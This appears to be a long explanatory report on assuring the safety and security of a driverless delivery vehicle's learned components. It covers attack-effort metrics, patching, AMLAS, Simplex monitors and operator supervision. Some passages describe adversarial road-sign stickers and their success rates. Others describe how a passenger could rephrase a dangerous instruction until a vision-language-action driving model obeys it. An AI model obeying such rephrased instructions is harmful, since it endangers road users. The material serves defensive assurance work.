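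Mathematical proof does not remove the difficulty, because a proof depends on assumptions about the attacker and the machine. *SoK* (2024), a survey of guarantees in software security, gives the example of seL4, a small operating-system core. Researchers proved that information could flow through its storage only where the security policy allowed. Five years later, the discovery of Spectre, a weakness in processors, revealed a leak that violated that property. A later version of the survey, *Guarantees in Security* (2024), concludes that security claims have to develop through counterexamples, much as scientific theories do.

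Proof still leaves an attacker fewer places to look. *The HACMS program*, an account of an American project to eliminate exploitable bugs, describes a test that found 325 bugs in various compilers, the programs that translate source code for a processor. One of the compilers, CompCert, had been largely proved correct. Its bugs were all in an unverified part or in the model of the hardware, and it had none of the middle-stage bugs found in every other compiler. A proof about the delivery vehicle's update software would let the testers spend more time on the gateway's hardware and the staff who hold the keys.

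### Effort in place of time

To make claims as precise as "one failure in 10,000 trips", security engineers need a unit to replace the trip. Littlewood, Brocklehurst and colleagues (1993), in *Towards Operational Measures of Computer Security*, proposed the attacker's effort, which would combine money, time, skill and experience, including practice on another copy of the system. Calendar time is unsuitable because a system that nobody attacks can run indefinitely without a breach, and a bribe may succeed in a minute.

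Littlewood and colleagues propose measuring security by the effort an attacker spends before the next breach, much as reliability engineers measure how long a machine runs before it fails. If that effort is *E*, the security function *R*(*x*) = P(*E* > *x*) gives the probability that the system withstands an effort of *x*. In the simplest case, each unit of effort has the same chance of success, and *R*(*x*) = e^(−*λx*), just as for a part with a constant failure rate.

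They saw reasons to doubt this simple case. Attackers try their best ideas first, which should make later hours less productive, but they also learn from failure, which has the opposite effect, and the two might cancel out. The formula also implies that only total effort matters, so 100 people who each try for an hour are as dangerous as one person who tries for 100 hours. That looks wrong for the delivery vehicle, because 100 amateurs would mostly try the same few passwords, while an expert with 100 hours could study the update system.

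A more basic objection is that attackers invent new attacks, so nobody can list them all in advance, whereas a reliability engineer can in principle list every input a program might receive. Littlewood and colleagues considered this objection serious but not decisive, because nature also produces inputs that nobody thought of, and the system's owner is surprised in both cases. They left the question to be settled by experiment.

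*Towards operational measures of computer security* (Olovsson, Jonsson and colleagues, 1995) then described two experiments on how to measure effort and reward. In work presented the next year, students had the task of breaking into a system. Ferraiolo and Ippolito (1996), in *Conference Report*, wrote that the breaches appeared to follow the simple exponential pattern, with an average of four hours. On that pattern, the system would withstand four hours of attack 37 per cent of the time and twelve hours 5 per cent of the time. This was encouraging for the theory, but students with a set task are a poor guide to what a criminal gang would do.

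The proposal did not become an accepted measure. *Quantified Security is a Weak Hypothesis* (2009) surveyed work from 1981 to 2008 and found that the validity of most methods for quantifying security was still strikingly unclear. Effort is still used in more limited ways. Slides from LAAS, a French research laboratory, describe a method that maps the steps by which an intruder could gain privileges and estimates the effort needed to defeat the security policy. The method is meant to track how security changes as people reconfigure a system, and to find the improvement that burdens users least. The feasibility points in ISO/SAE 21434 also take account of time, expertise and equipment, though experts judge these instead of measuring them.

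To use a measure of attack effort in a fault tree, an assessor would also have to know how much effort attackers will spend each year. Littlewood and colleagues deliberately set that question aside because the answer is hard to find out and depends on the system's surroundings. The effort needed for an attack also changes once somebody publishes a method, as with the attack on the delivery vehicle's brakes. An attack test can at most support a statement such as "four experienced testers with the source code failed to get in after six weeks". That is useful for comparing two versions of the software, but it doesn't provide a figure that can be multiplied by the failure rate of a brake circuit.

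### Success rates for altered road signs

Researchers can measure how often a particular attack works once somebody tries it. One well-studied attack alters road signs to make a learned component misread or overlook them. In 2018 Kevin Eykholt and colleagues reported that stickers on a stop sign fooled a research model in every laboratory image and in 84.8 per cent of video frames from a moving car. They had trained the model themselves, and it only had to label signs, not find them in a street scene. A year earlier, Jiajun Lu and colleagues had found that systems that must also find the sign still recognised altered ones from most distances and angles.

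A success rate per frame overstates the danger if the car has many chances to recognise the sign. Suppose an attack fools the classifier in 85 per cent of frames, and the car stores a stop sign once the classifier has recognised it in a single frame. If errors were independent between frames, the chance of the attack succeeding in ten frames in a row would be 0.85¹⁰, or 20 per cent, and for 30 frames it would be below 1 per cent. Successive frames look alike, so the true chance would be higher, but it could still be well below 85 per cent.

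Attacks on traffic-sign recognition have fooled some commercial systems but not others. In 2020 the security company McAfee got some older Teslas to read a slightly altered 35-mile-an-hour sign as 85, although a newer version of the camera system did not make the mistake. Ningfei Wang and colleagues tested published attacks on commercial systems more widely in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2025). Some attacks worked every time against a particular function of a particular system, but they did not generalise, and the overall success rate was much lower than earlier research had suggested.

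Wang and colleagues think one major reason is that many commercial systems keep a detected sign in memory until the car has passed it. This makes it harder to hide a real sign, because the attack must work throughout the approach. It can also make it easier to plant a false sign, because the system needs to detect it only briefly. In many cars the sign reader only shows the driver a symbol, so even a successful attack would not make the car drive through a junction without stopping. The risk is greater for a driverless vehicle that acts on the sign, unless it also checks a map.

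The low overall rate would be reassuring if the fault were random, since drivers would meet the average case. But an attacker can buy the same model of car, try different alterations in private and use only the one that works. For that model, the 100 per cent result is more relevant. An assessor still can't infer from it how many people will attempt the attack, because stealing the sign is an easier way to cause a collision at a junction.

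### Building safety and security from parts

A failure analysis works upwards from components, so it matters whether security can be built up in the same way. The participants in the 2024 seminar thought that a system's safety can be built up from its parts but its security cannot. Troubitsyna and colleagues report this view without giving an argument for it, and the claim about safety is hard to reconcile with their own view that safety is a property of the whole system.

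At the crossing, engineers can assess one aspect of the system's safety from its parts, by adding the reaction and braking distances and comparing the total with the detector's range. This works because a single quantity connects the parts and the engineers know how each part affects it. No such sum would have predicted the operator's misreading of his screen or the loss of the Mars Polar Lander. Engineers can therefore work out the safety of a whole system from its parts only where they have identified every interaction that matters.

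The second half of the statement is also too strong. In the late 1980s Daryl McCullough showed that two systems could each meet an accepted definition of secrecy but leak information when connected. He also proposed a stricter definition that still holds when systems are connected. In 2001 Ran Canetti published a framework in which cryptographic protocols proven secure stay secure when other protocols run alongside them.

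Both properties therefore compose under stated conditions, but an attacker has a reason to break those conditions. The delivery vehicle's safety case might assume that traffic on the internal network never delays a braking command. That could hold for years in ordinary use, but someone who learns of the assumption can flood the network while the vehicle is at the crossing and delay its braking, even though every component still passes its own tests. Although a safety engineer can often accept a condition because breaches are rare, a security engineer has to consider who could cause one.

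### Patch tonight or test for three weeks

Once a method for disabling a vehicle's brakes is public, the security team wants to install a patch that night, while the safety team wants three weeks of tests first. Troubitsyna and colleagues say that a key challenge is to reconcile frequent updates with the traditional preference for minimal change. ONR describes the same trade-off for nuclear plants, where patching brings risk and disruption, but not patching leaves a weakness that someone could exploit.

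Whether the makers should patch tonight or test first depends on the rate of attack, which is the number they are least able to measure. Suppose an untested patch has a 0.5 per cent chance of introducing a fault that injures someone. If an attacker has a one-in-1,000 chance each day of injuring someone through the unpatched weakness, waiting three weeks carries a risk of about 2.1 per cent, and the makers should patch tonight. Before publication, the daily chance might have been one in 100,000. Waiting would then have carried a risk of about 0.02 per cent, and they should have tested first.

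Temporary protections and tests agreed in advance can make the choice less stark. In the Jeep case, the mobile operator Sprint blocked the attackers' route through its network, which gave some protection to cars whose owners had not yet installed the new software from a USB stick or at a dealer. The delivery company could park its fleet for a day and run a short list of tests that the two teams had already agreed. If the list included reaction time, an afternoon of track tests would reveal any delay like the one the encryption patch caused. The remaining tests could continue while a few vehicles ran the patch.

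Update rules manage the conflict mainly through procedure. Under UN Regulation 156, a manufacturer needs an audited system for managing software updates. Before releasing an update, the manufacturer must identify which vehicles and other systems it affects and record whether it changes anything that an authority has approved. If it does, the manufacturer must go back to the authority. If installation fails, the vehicle must be able to return to its earlier software or reach a safe state. ISO 24089, a voluntary standard from 2023, covers the engineering of updates in more detail.

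UN Regulation 155, by contrast, requires manufacturers to deal with threats and vulnerabilities within a "reasonable timeframe". The rules do not set that period in days or give a formula for weighing it against retesting. They also depend on the manufacturer's own account of what a patch affects. An engineer who regards encryption as separate from braking could honestly record that the patch changes nothing relevant to stopping distance.

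The vehicle also becomes less safe over time if its software stays the same. ONR notes that security controls weaken as attackers' abilities and technology improve, which may shorten the useful life of equipment. An operator might have to retire a delivery vehicle with sound brakes because nobody supplies patches for its gateway any more.

### Reopening the safety case for attacks

In 2013 Robin Bloomfield, Kateryna Netkachova and Robert Stroud proposed an approach that does not need an attack rate to get started. They called it security-informed safety, and summed it up in the slogan that if a system is not secure, it is not safe. Assessors take an existing safety case and go through it claim by claim, asking how an attacker could make each claim false. They also ask whether the evidence itself can be trusted. For the delivery vehicle, the review might begin like this:

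| Claim in the safety case | How an attacker could defeat it | What the makers would need to add |
|---|---|---|
| The detector and radar brake fail independently | Reach both through the shared gateway | Separate update routes, and attack tests of the separation |
| The detector reports pedestrians at 25 metres | Corrupt the training images, or change the threshold afterwards | Records of where the images came from; tests of the signature check |
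| The operator hears few false alarms | Trigger alarms on purpose until he stops responding | An experiment with operators under a flood of alarms |
| Track tests confirm the stopping distance | Falsify the results before the assessor sees them | Protected test records |

The third row is an example of what the method can add. The human-factors team had treated false alarms as a property of the detector, with a rate that the machine-learning team could measure. But an attacker who can trigger false alarms at will can use this nuisance to disable the operator.

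ONR sets out a related risk assessment in seven steps. Assessors describe the system, decide which threats and existing analyses matter, and resolve conflicts between safety requirements and security policies. They then look for hazards and vulnerabilities in the design, work out specific attacks, and rank these by the capabilities they require and the harm they could do. Finally, they test how far the conclusions depend on their assumptions about attackers. The ranking does not predict how often attacks will happen, so assessors can use it to decide which weakness to fix first, but not to tell whether the remaining risk is below a numerical target.

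The main objection is that the method starts from a safety case and so finds only attacks that lead to accidents. Stealing customers' addresses, for example, makes none of the claims in the table false. Neither does stopping every vehicle at the kerb and demanding money, if the safety case counts stopping there as safe. According to Zhao, a security problem can defeat a safety argument without becoming a safety problem. On that reading, the method was not meant as a substitute for a full security assessment, and the objection applies only to companies that use it as one.

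Such a company could also settle conflicts too quickly in favour of safety. Cameras that record every crossing would help investigators after a collision, and reviewers of the safety case might add encryption to protect the recordings as evidence. But someone would still have to ask whether the company should keep pictures of everyone who crosses the road, and checking claims about stopping distance would not prompt them to do so.

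## Whether machine-learning test results support a safety claim

Even if the makers of the delivery vehicle protect its detector from tampering, they may still not know what the detector's test score means for the safety of someone on a crossing. Suppose the detector finds the pedestrian in 99 per cent of the held-out images that contain one. A machine-learning researcher compares that figure with other detectors' scores on the same images, and considers it a good result if the best of the others scored 98. A safety engineer wants to know which pedestrians the detector missed, and whether it would miss the same people every time.

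In ordinary software, a reviewer can trace a requirement, such as commanding full braking within a tenth of a second of the operator's stop order, to the code that implements it and the tests that exercise that code. Nobody can do this for "recognise pedestrians", because the detector's behaviour comes from millions of learned parameters and its requirements exist partly as a collection of photographs. Troubitsyna and colleagues add that conventional hardware follows physical laws and conventional software follows logical ones, which engineers can use to decide what to control and test. There is no comparable theory of how learned components fail. The researchers argue that this limits such components, for now, to functions whose failure people can accept, and that engineers should learn from those applications.

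### Misses per image and misses per person

The camera takes many images as the vehicle approaches a crossing, so missing a pedestrian in one of them hardly matters. Suppose the vehicle brakes too late only if the detector misses the pedestrian in ten images in a row. If it misses the pedestrian in 1 per cent of images and the misses are independent, the chance of ten misses in a row is 0.01¹⁰, or one in 100 billion billion.

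Suppose that one pedestrian in 1,000 is someone the detector always misses, such as a person carrying a large sheet of cardboard. Taking ten more pictures of such a person will not help, so the risk per encounter is at least 0.001. The detector can still score 99 per cent, with 0.1 percentage points of the error coming from these people and 0.9 from scattered misses of other pedestrians. If the engineers eliminated every scattered miss, the score would rise to 99.9 per cent, but the risk would still be 0.001. At that risk, if someone steps out in front of each of the operator's ten vehicles five times a day, one of the vehicles will fail to brake in time about every 20 days.

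A large number of images can make a test look more thorough than it is. Suppose a system misses one kind of pedestrian, and 1 in 1,000 pedestrians is of that kind. If 10,000 test images show only 500 different pedestrians, the chance that none of them is of that kind is 0.999⁵⁰⁰, or 61 per cent. Treating the images as 10,000 independent trials would overstate the precision of the score, and the test would probably show no sign of the problem.

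In *CUBICS*, Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026) show how far a real detector's performance in particular conditions can differ from its average. They trained a recent version of YOLO on a public dataset of driving images, then sorted its results by weather and time of day.

| Conditions | People in the images | People found | Estimated chance of finding a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 24,650 | 16,101 | 65% |
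| Clear, daytime | 4,242 | 2,758 | 65% |
| Rain, night | 375 | 218 | 58% |
| Fog, dawn or dusk | 22 | 5 | 25% |

The last estimate is 6/24 rather than 5/22 because the method adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure before dividing. This keeps very small samples from producing unjustified certainty. The detector missed the only truck that appeared on a foggy night, for example, and the method gives a one-in-three chance of detection, marked as mostly uncertain, instead of zero. For people in fog, an ordinary 95 per cent interval runs from about 8 to 45 per cent, so 22 people are enough to show that the detector does worse in fog, unless most of them came from the same few pictures.

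Herd and colleagues keep a separate estimate for each situation, so that engineers can see where the detector is weak and where they lack data. But the method can only separate labelled situations. The labels in the image collection cover the weather and time of day, but not what people are carrying.

### Six stages from requirement to detector

AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), the York method for learned components, is meant to connect a safety requirement to a trained model. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) describes its six stages, using a stop-sign detector as an example. Engineers collect evidence at each stage and use it to fill in part of a safety case.

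The first stage, safety scoping, begins with the vehicle. The delivery vehicle needs 15 metres to stop, so its makers might require the detector to report anyone on or entering the crossing by the time the vehicle is 25 metres away. That requirement includes nothing about images or scores, and would be the same if a person did the detecting. The evidence is a record of how the engineers derived the requirement from the hazard analysis, the speed limit and the brakes.

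In the second stage, the engineers turn the requirement into a measurable target. Paterson and colleagues require their detector to find stop signs in 95 per cent of frames taken within 80 metres. If this is an average over all signs, a detector could meet it while never seeing one sign in 20. Paterson and colleagues then combine missed signs, false detections and position errors into one score, mean average precision, which must be at least 0.90. This score can rise when false detections become rarer, even if the detector misses as many signs as before, so they also ask engineers to show that the threshold satisfies each original requirement. The delivery vehicle's makers could avoid part of the problem by setting a target for whole approaches to a crossing. Expert reviews or simulations would then provide evidence that a detector meeting the target keeps the vehicle safe.

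The third stage concerns the data, which should be relevant, accurate, balanced and complete. In the stop-sign example, the pictures came from Germany although the car was to drive in Britain, and too few showed heavy rain, so the team added synthetic ones. Completeness is the hardest property to achieve. The example lists six features, such as fog, glare and damage to the sign, with three or four levels each, which gives 1,728 combinations, including impossible ones. If the makers of the delivery vehicle used a list of that size and added five kinds of carried object, they would have 8,640 combinations. Their data report should also state that the test images came from a survey of one week in June.

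During the fourth stage, model learning, the team tests several candidate detectors and logs its decisions. Some detectors will miss fewer people, while others will raise fewer false alarms. The choice affects how often the remote operator hears a false alarm, so the human-factors team also needs to see the log.

In the fifth stage, verification, people who did not train the detector test it on images that its developers have not used. They deliberately include many difficult cases, such as partly hidden people in poor light. This is a good way to find weaknesses, but the score doesn't estimate how often the detector will fail in ordinary use. Mathematical proofs can sometimes show that small changes to an image will not alter the result, but many networks used in industry are still too large for these methods.

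The last stage is deployment. The computer in the stop-sign example needs a compressed version of the network with less precise weights, so the engineers repeat their tests on that computer. On the delivery vehicle, the same tests would show that the encryption patch had slowed the detector. The makers also have to monitor whether their assumptions, such as false alarms being rare, still hold in use.

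Paterson and colleagues leave open how to set precise safety measures for a learned component, how to justify the data requirements and how to design the monitoring. A team using AMLAS therefore knows which gaps its argument must fill, but still has to show that it has filled them adequately.

### An emergency brake in a simulator

In *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022) applied AMLAS to SMIRK, an open-source emergency braking system for pedestrians. They believed this was the first comprehensive use of the method by anyone outside the York group that developed it. SMIRK's radar detects an object ahead, and a network based on YOLO checks the camera image for a pedestrian. The safety case has 34 items of evidence and argument, although the system can only brake and operates only in a very narrow set of conditions on rural roads.

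Borg and colleagues require the network to miss no more than 7 per cent of pedestrians within 50 metres in single images. In 99 per cent of five-image sequences, each covering half a second, it may miss a pedestrian within 80 metres in at most one image. The sequence requirement is much stricter if misses are random. A network that missed 7 per cent of pedestrians at random would meet the one-miss limit in only about 96 per cent of sequences, and would have to miss only about 3 per cent to pass. But a network that missed the same 1 per cent of pedestrians in every image could also pass if it made few other mistakes.

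All of this took place in a simulator, and Borg and colleagues warn against using SMIRK in a real vehicle. They found that synthetic images particularly limit the value of the negative examples, which show things other than pedestrians. A simulator contains only the objects someone has modelled, so a low rate of false alarms there is weak evidence of how the system would respond to wheelie bins or advertising boards on a real street. They also left out security, because ISO 21448 excludes attacks. They evaluated the safety case through workshops and peer review. The project shows that outsiders can follow AMLAS and publish a complete argument for others to examine, but not that the method would reduce collisions.

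### From component errors to vehicle risk

Participants in the 2024 seminar denied that a component such as SMIRK's network can be safe or unsafe by itself. A detector with a given score might be adequate in a pavement robot that stops within half a metre but dangerous in a van on a fast road. Troubitsyna and colleagues want engineers to attach measures to requirements instead of components. They also call for methods that work both from a system's safety targets down to its components and from component results back up to the system.

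Dong and colleagues work down from the system to its components by combining hazard analysis with fault trees and setting a target for each learned classifier's probability of misclassifying a random input. They tried the methods on simulated underwater vehicles and a real ground vehicle. For the delivery vehicle, suppose the makers accept one failure to brake per million encounters, and the separate radar brake fails independently in 1 in 1,000 encounters. The camera detector may then also fail in 1 in 1,000.

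The permitted error per image depends on how the misses cluster. If a failure takes ten misses in a row and the misses are independent, a detector that misses half of all images is good enough, because 0.5¹⁰ is about one in 1,000. If every miss falls on the same few people, the detector can miss no more than 0.1 per cent of images. These limits differ by a factor of 500, and the average score does not show which one applies. A target per random input is therefore useful here only if an "input" means a whole approach to a crossing, or if the team has measured the clustering.

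Engineers can estimate the overall failure rate by multiplying the failure rate in each situation by the share of encounters that occur in it, then adding the results. Suppose 2 per cent of encounters happen in fog, and the detector fails in one encounter in 200 there but only one in 10,000 otherwise. The overall rate is about one failure in 5,000 encounters, and half of the failures happen in fog. If fog accounts for 10 per cent of encounters in November, the rate that month rises to about one in 1,700, although the detector has not changed. A safety claim based on this calculation therefore needs weather records as well as test results.

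Such calculations cover only one component. Herd and colleagues think a complete statistical model of a whole system is usually infeasible, so they assess each component separately. One component's results could in principle feed into the assessment of the next, but they leave that step to future work. In practice, they write, safety cases use numbers for selected components and qualitative reasoning for the rest. In *Effective and reflective assurance for AI-based autonomy*, Burton, Zou and Shahbeigi Roudposhti (2025) analyse why arguments about AI-based systems remain uncertain and propose extensions to conventional assurance methods. They expect these extensions, even combined, to go only some way towards closing the gap with conventional safety-critical systems.

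### A monitor that can overrule the detector

If nobody can show that the detector is good enough, engineers can limit the harm its errors cause. One established design is the Simplex architecture, which *GURU* (2026) traces to work by Sha in 2001. An unverified component controls the machine in normal use. A decision module monitors the machine and switches control to a simpler, verified fallback when the machine nears the edge of its safe envelope, the set of states from which it can still avoid harm. Aerospace engineers have applied this design to flight control and spacecraft.

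On the delivery vehicle, a monitor could read the distance to the nearest object from the radar and the speed from the wheels. It would calculate the stopping distance, add 3 metres, and brake if the object was closer than the total. At 10 metres per second, it would brake at 18 metres. The monitor does not need to recognise pedestrians, so the sheet of cardboard would not interfere with it. Engineers could write the rule as ordinary code and trace every requirement to it.

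This protection makes the vehicle slower and less useful. The monitor brakes for a drifting bin bag. To be sure of stopping for someone who steps out from behind a parked van 5 metres ahead, it would have to hold the vehicle to 18 kilometres an hour, half its permitted maximum. The seminar participants considered safety envelopes and diverse components the most promising designs, but Troubitsyna and colleagues report that safeguarding a learned component with conventional ones removes much of the learned component's ability to cope with new situations. The participants also doubted that anyone could write rule-based monitors for some learned components. Checking whether a planned path crosses an obstacle is easier than writing rules for what counts as a person.

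*GURU* notes that confidence estimates become less reliable under distribution shift, which is when the vehicle most needs an independent check. This is a drawback of using the detector's own confidence as the trigger, although doing so would take less work than building a separate monitor.

The designers also have to decide whether the monitor or the detector prevails when they disagree. In the Simplex design the fallback always prevails, which is sound if stopping is always safe. Suppose the monitor brakes needlessly at one crossing in 500. The ten vehicles pass 2,000 crossings a day, so they would make 80 needless stops in the 20 days it takes to meet one pedestrian whom the detector would have missed. Each needless stop could cause a rear-end collision. The Simplex rule prevents more harm than it causes only if an average needless stop does less than one-eightieth of the harm of hitting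 the pedestrian.

Troubitsyna and colleagues call this arbitration an open challenge. One suggestion from the seminar was to compare both components' outputs with a detailed map while the vehicle is driving. Another was to check whether each output is plausible over time, since a real person does not vanish between one image and the next.

SMIRK gives its learned component more authority. The radar finds the object, but the car brakes only if the network recognises a pedestrian, and a "safety cage" rejects pictures that do not resemble the training data. Borg and colleagues reasoned that a driver can still brake for a pedestrian the system misses, but has almost no chance to counteract needless braking. That is defensible for a car with an attentive driver. In the delivery vehicle, the same arrangement could be fatal, because the cage might reject a correct detection of the woman with the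 cardboard as unfamiliar, and the vehicle would keep going. A driverless vehicle should instead slow down when a picture does not resemble the training data.

### When one network does the driving

Some vehicles have no separate detector to test or overrule, because a single network turns sensor data into steering and acceleration. Ellis, Wigness and Fiondella (2023) distinguish these end-to-end designs from modular ones, in which one part perceives the scene and another plans the route through it. Their survey, *A Mapping of Assurance Techniques for Learning Enabled Autonomous Systems*, covers only modular designs, partly because people can tell what each module is responsible for and partly because industry and government used them more often at the time.

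An end-to-end network never has to report a pedestrian, so its makers cannot test whether it detects pedestrians at 25 metres. They can still test whether the vehicle stops in time. These tests count encounters instead of images, so testers need not work out how misses cluster, but each encounter requires a track test or a simulation instead of a photograph. By the 3/*n* rule, showing that the vehicle fails in fewer than one encounter in 1,000 takes about 3,000 encounters without a failure. Even then, the average could hide a higher failure rate for a rare kind of pedestrian. When the vehicle does fail, engineers may be unable to tell whether the network overlooked the pedestrian or misjudged the distance. The radar monitor would still work, since it needs only speed and distance.

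Vision-language-action models take in camera images and instructions in ordinary language, and produce driving commands and written explanations. Yu, Ishikawa and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems*, warn that a vehicle driven by such a model might obey an order to reverse without properly checking what is behind it. They argue that earlier safety-case methods do not cover hazards from users' instructions. AMLAS was not designed for these models, since Paterson and colleagues concentrate on conventional supervised learning rather than large language models.

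Yu and colleagues' method, RAISE, extends the usual hazard analysis to cover instructions in nine driving situations, including overtaking and reversing. It provides two safety case templates, one for arguing that the vehicle rejects dangerous instructions and the other for arguing that it accepts suitable ones. Both are needed because a vehicle that refused every instruction would satisfy the first. The analysis has to consider the scene as well as the words, since "turn left" may be harmless at an empty junction but dangerous with a cyclist alongside.

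RAISE was applied to SimLingo, a research system, in the CARLA driving simulator. This example shows how to organise the argument but gives little evidence about what passengers on a real road would say. Average scores can again mislead, because a model that rejects 99 per cent of dangerous instructions in a test might still obey one particular wording every time. A passenger who wants to go faster can keep rephrasing the request until one version works.

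Yu and colleagues say that the written explanations help passengers understand what the vehicle is doing. An assessor should give them less weight, because an explanation that the vehicle is stopping for a pedestrian does not prove that the pedestrian caused it to brake. Engineers could test this by removing the pedestrian from the simulated scene and checking whether both the explanation and the braking change.

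## How much credit human supervision deserves

When engineers cannot show that a learned component is good enough, they often have a person supervise it. Suppose the delivery vehicle's detector misjudges one dangerous crossing in 1,000, and the analysts assume that the remote operator catches 99 per cent of its mistakes. In their fault tree, they multiply the detector's error rate by the operator's 1 per cent miss rate and calculate that the vehicle fails at one dangerous crossing in 100,000. Collecting more photographs would rarely bring a hundredfold improvement with so little effort.

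But the operator can catch only the mistakes that the detector refers to him, and it will not refer the woman with the cardboard if it confidently classifies her as street furniture. If it refers only half of the scenes it misclassifies, the vehicle fails at no fewer than one dangerous crossing in 2,000, however good the operator is. He must also be free when a scene is referred. Twenty false alarms a day at half a minute each take up 10 minutes of a ten-hour shift, so he is busy with another vehicle 1.7 per cent of the time. That already exceeds the 1 per cent of failures that the analysts allowed him, and with 60 false alarms a day it would be 5 per cent. Engineers therefore cannot measure an operator's success rate apart from the system he works in.

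### Bainbridge's ironies

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983) explained in *Ironies of Automation* why this kind of rescue is hard to arrange. She wrote mainly about industrial plants, with some examples from aircraft cockpits. Designers who consider people unreliable automate whatever they can and leave the operator the tasks they could not work out how to automate. The operator usually has to watch the machine and take over when it fails.

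Both tasks get harder as the machine improves. Skills fade without use, so an experienced operator who has only monitored a plant for a long time may no longer be good at running it. He takes over when something has already gone wrong, so he needs more skill than usual, and he lacks an up-to-date picture of the process. The delivery vehicle's operator has two seconds to get that picture, whereas Bainbridge notes that people who ran plants by hand might come in 15 to 30 minutes early to get a feel for what the process was doing.

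Citing laboratory studies, Bainbridge writes that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where little happens. An alarm can replace constant watching, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. Making operators keep a log does not help much, because people can write numbers down without noticing what they are. If a company installed a computer because human judgement was not good enough, the operator has no sound basis for deciding which of the computer's decisions to overrule.

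Bainbridge's remedies depend on how quickly a failure develops. Where shutting down is simple and cheap, the machine should do it automatically. Where the process can be left for several minutes, a person can work out what is happening and act. For failures that take only seconds, she requires a reliable automatic response. If nobody can provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, she would not build the process. Operators also need regular practice, on the real controls or a simulator. The most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training, because their operators get the least practice at work. *The ironies of automation... still going strong at 30?* (Baxter, Rooksby and colleagues, 2012) uses case studies from three technology-dependent fields to identify where the ironies persisted.

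According to ONR's study, British nuclear safety principles also call for designers to minimise dependence on human action for keeping a plant safe, and no human intervention should be necessary for 30 minutes after a fast-acting fault. By comparison, the delivery vehicle's operator has two seconds.

### Putting a number on the operator

Human reliability analysis is the usual way to estimate the probability of human error for the fault tree. Analysts list the human actions that safety depends on, break each one into tasks, and give each task a basic error probability. They then adjust that probability for conditions such as time pressure, stress or a confusing display.

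HEART, a method that the British ergonomist Jeremy Williams developed in the 1980s, shows how much judgement it takes to estimate the probability of human error. It gives a basic error probability of 0.09 for a fairly simple task done rapidly or with scant attention, and 0.02 for a routine, highly practised, rapid task. A shortage of time can multiply that probability by up to 11, and the analyst decides what proportion *p* of the effect applies. The adjusted probability is the basic one multiplied by (11 − 1)*p* + 1.

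Suppose two analysts assess the operator's order to stop. One chooses 0.09 and applies a fifth of the time-pressure effect, which gives 0.09 × 3, or 27 per cent. The other regards the task as routine, chooses 0.02 and applies a tenth of the effect, which gives 0.02 × 2, or 4 per cent. Both have followed the method, but their answers differ by a factor of almost seven, and neither answer supports the 1 per cent in the fault tree.

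A study that began in 2006 at the Halden reactor simulator in Norway compared analysts' predictions of how crews would cope with simulated accidents with how real crews did. The analysts' results varied considerably between methods, and a later American study found large differences between teams using the same method. ONR says the numbers should ideally come from experience, which is scarce for new kinds of work with learned components. It cites the return of control to a driver when automation fails as an example of how hard it is to assess cooperation between people and automation.

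Critics such as Leveson and Thomas reject such probabilities. Defenders can reply that leaving the operator out of the calculation also assigns him a probability of zero or one. They can also use the method for ranking. In the example, both analysts would find that more time to respond makes the error less likely, so the makers could act on that without agreeing on a figure.

### Long watches and sudden takeovers

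The laboratory studies that Bainbridge cites go back to Norman Mackworth, who investigated why British radar operators were missing submarines during the Second World War. His volunteers watched a pointer step round a blank dial for two hours and had to press a key whenever it made a double jump, which happened 12 times every half hour. They missed about 16 per cent of the jumps in the first half hour, about 26 per cent in the second, and a similar share after that.

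The volunteers still caught nearly three-quarters of the jumps, so Bainbridge's word "impossible" is too strong for this result. However, they had 24 chances an hour to stay in practice, while the delivery vehicle's operator faces a real emergency about once a month.

In 1993, Raja Parasuraman and colleagues studied how well people supervise an automatic system. Participants flew a simple simulated aircraft while the system watched the engines, and they had to notice when it missed a fault. They caught about a third of its failures when its reliability stayed constant, and about four-fifths when its reliability varied between good and poor. When they had nothing else to do, they caught nearly all of them. The probability of a missed failure in a fault tree can therefore be very different for the same kind of person, depending on how the machine behaves and what other work the person has.

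Takeover experiments measure how drivers respond after an alarm. In a 2013 simulator study by Christian Gold and colleagues, drivers received a warning five or seven seconds before they would reach an obstacle. Those given five seconds reacted about a second sooner but generally handled the car worse. In 2017 Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton asked 26 drivers to resume control at motorway speed with no emergency. The median time to take over was about 4.6 seconds for drivers who had been watching the road and about 6.1 seconds for those who had been reading, and the slowest took more than 20 seconds.

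A 2019 meta-analysis by Bo Zhang and colleagues pooled 129 studies and found that drivers took about 2.7 seconds on average to take over from the automation. They were slower if they were holding a phone or tablet, and faster if the situation was urgent or if they had already been through a takeover in the same experiment. The effect of practice makes the results harder to apply, because a real emergency may be a driver's first takeover. A safety case also needs data on the slowest drivers, which an average does not provide.

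Recent work still does not fully establish how takeover times relate to safety. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (2025), a systematic review, describes the relationship between takeover time, available time and outcome only qualitatively, as a preliminary basis for deciding how much warning drivers need. *Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition* (2025) explores adapting that warning time instead of fixing it. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (2026) notes that a fast takeover may still be poor, because a driver who has taken the wheel may not yet understand the scene.

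Much of this research comes from simulators, where researchers can repeat a dangerous situation exactly. But participants know they are being tested and that no one can get hurt, and they seldom sit through weeks in which nothing happens. Recordings of ordinary driving avoid these problems, but they make response times harder to measure. With driver-assistance systems that need constant supervision, people often step in without any alarm, so researchers have no clear moment from which to time the response. The naturalistic study measures from the moment the system disengages, which does not show how long the driver took to notice the danger.

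### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car operated by Uber's Advanced Technologies Group killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself, and an employee sat in the driver's seat to supervise it. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the crash from the car's data and camera footage.

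The radar detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, and the software classified her as a vehicle. Over the next four seconds, the classification changed repeatedly between vehicle, bicycle and "other". At each change the software stopped using its record of where she had been, so it treated her as a new object that was standing still or, a moment later, travelling along the next lane. It never classified her as a pedestrian, and its design did not account for people crossing outside a crosswalk. Uber's cars had driven that route about 50,000 times, and the company trained its operators to expect people to cross that way.

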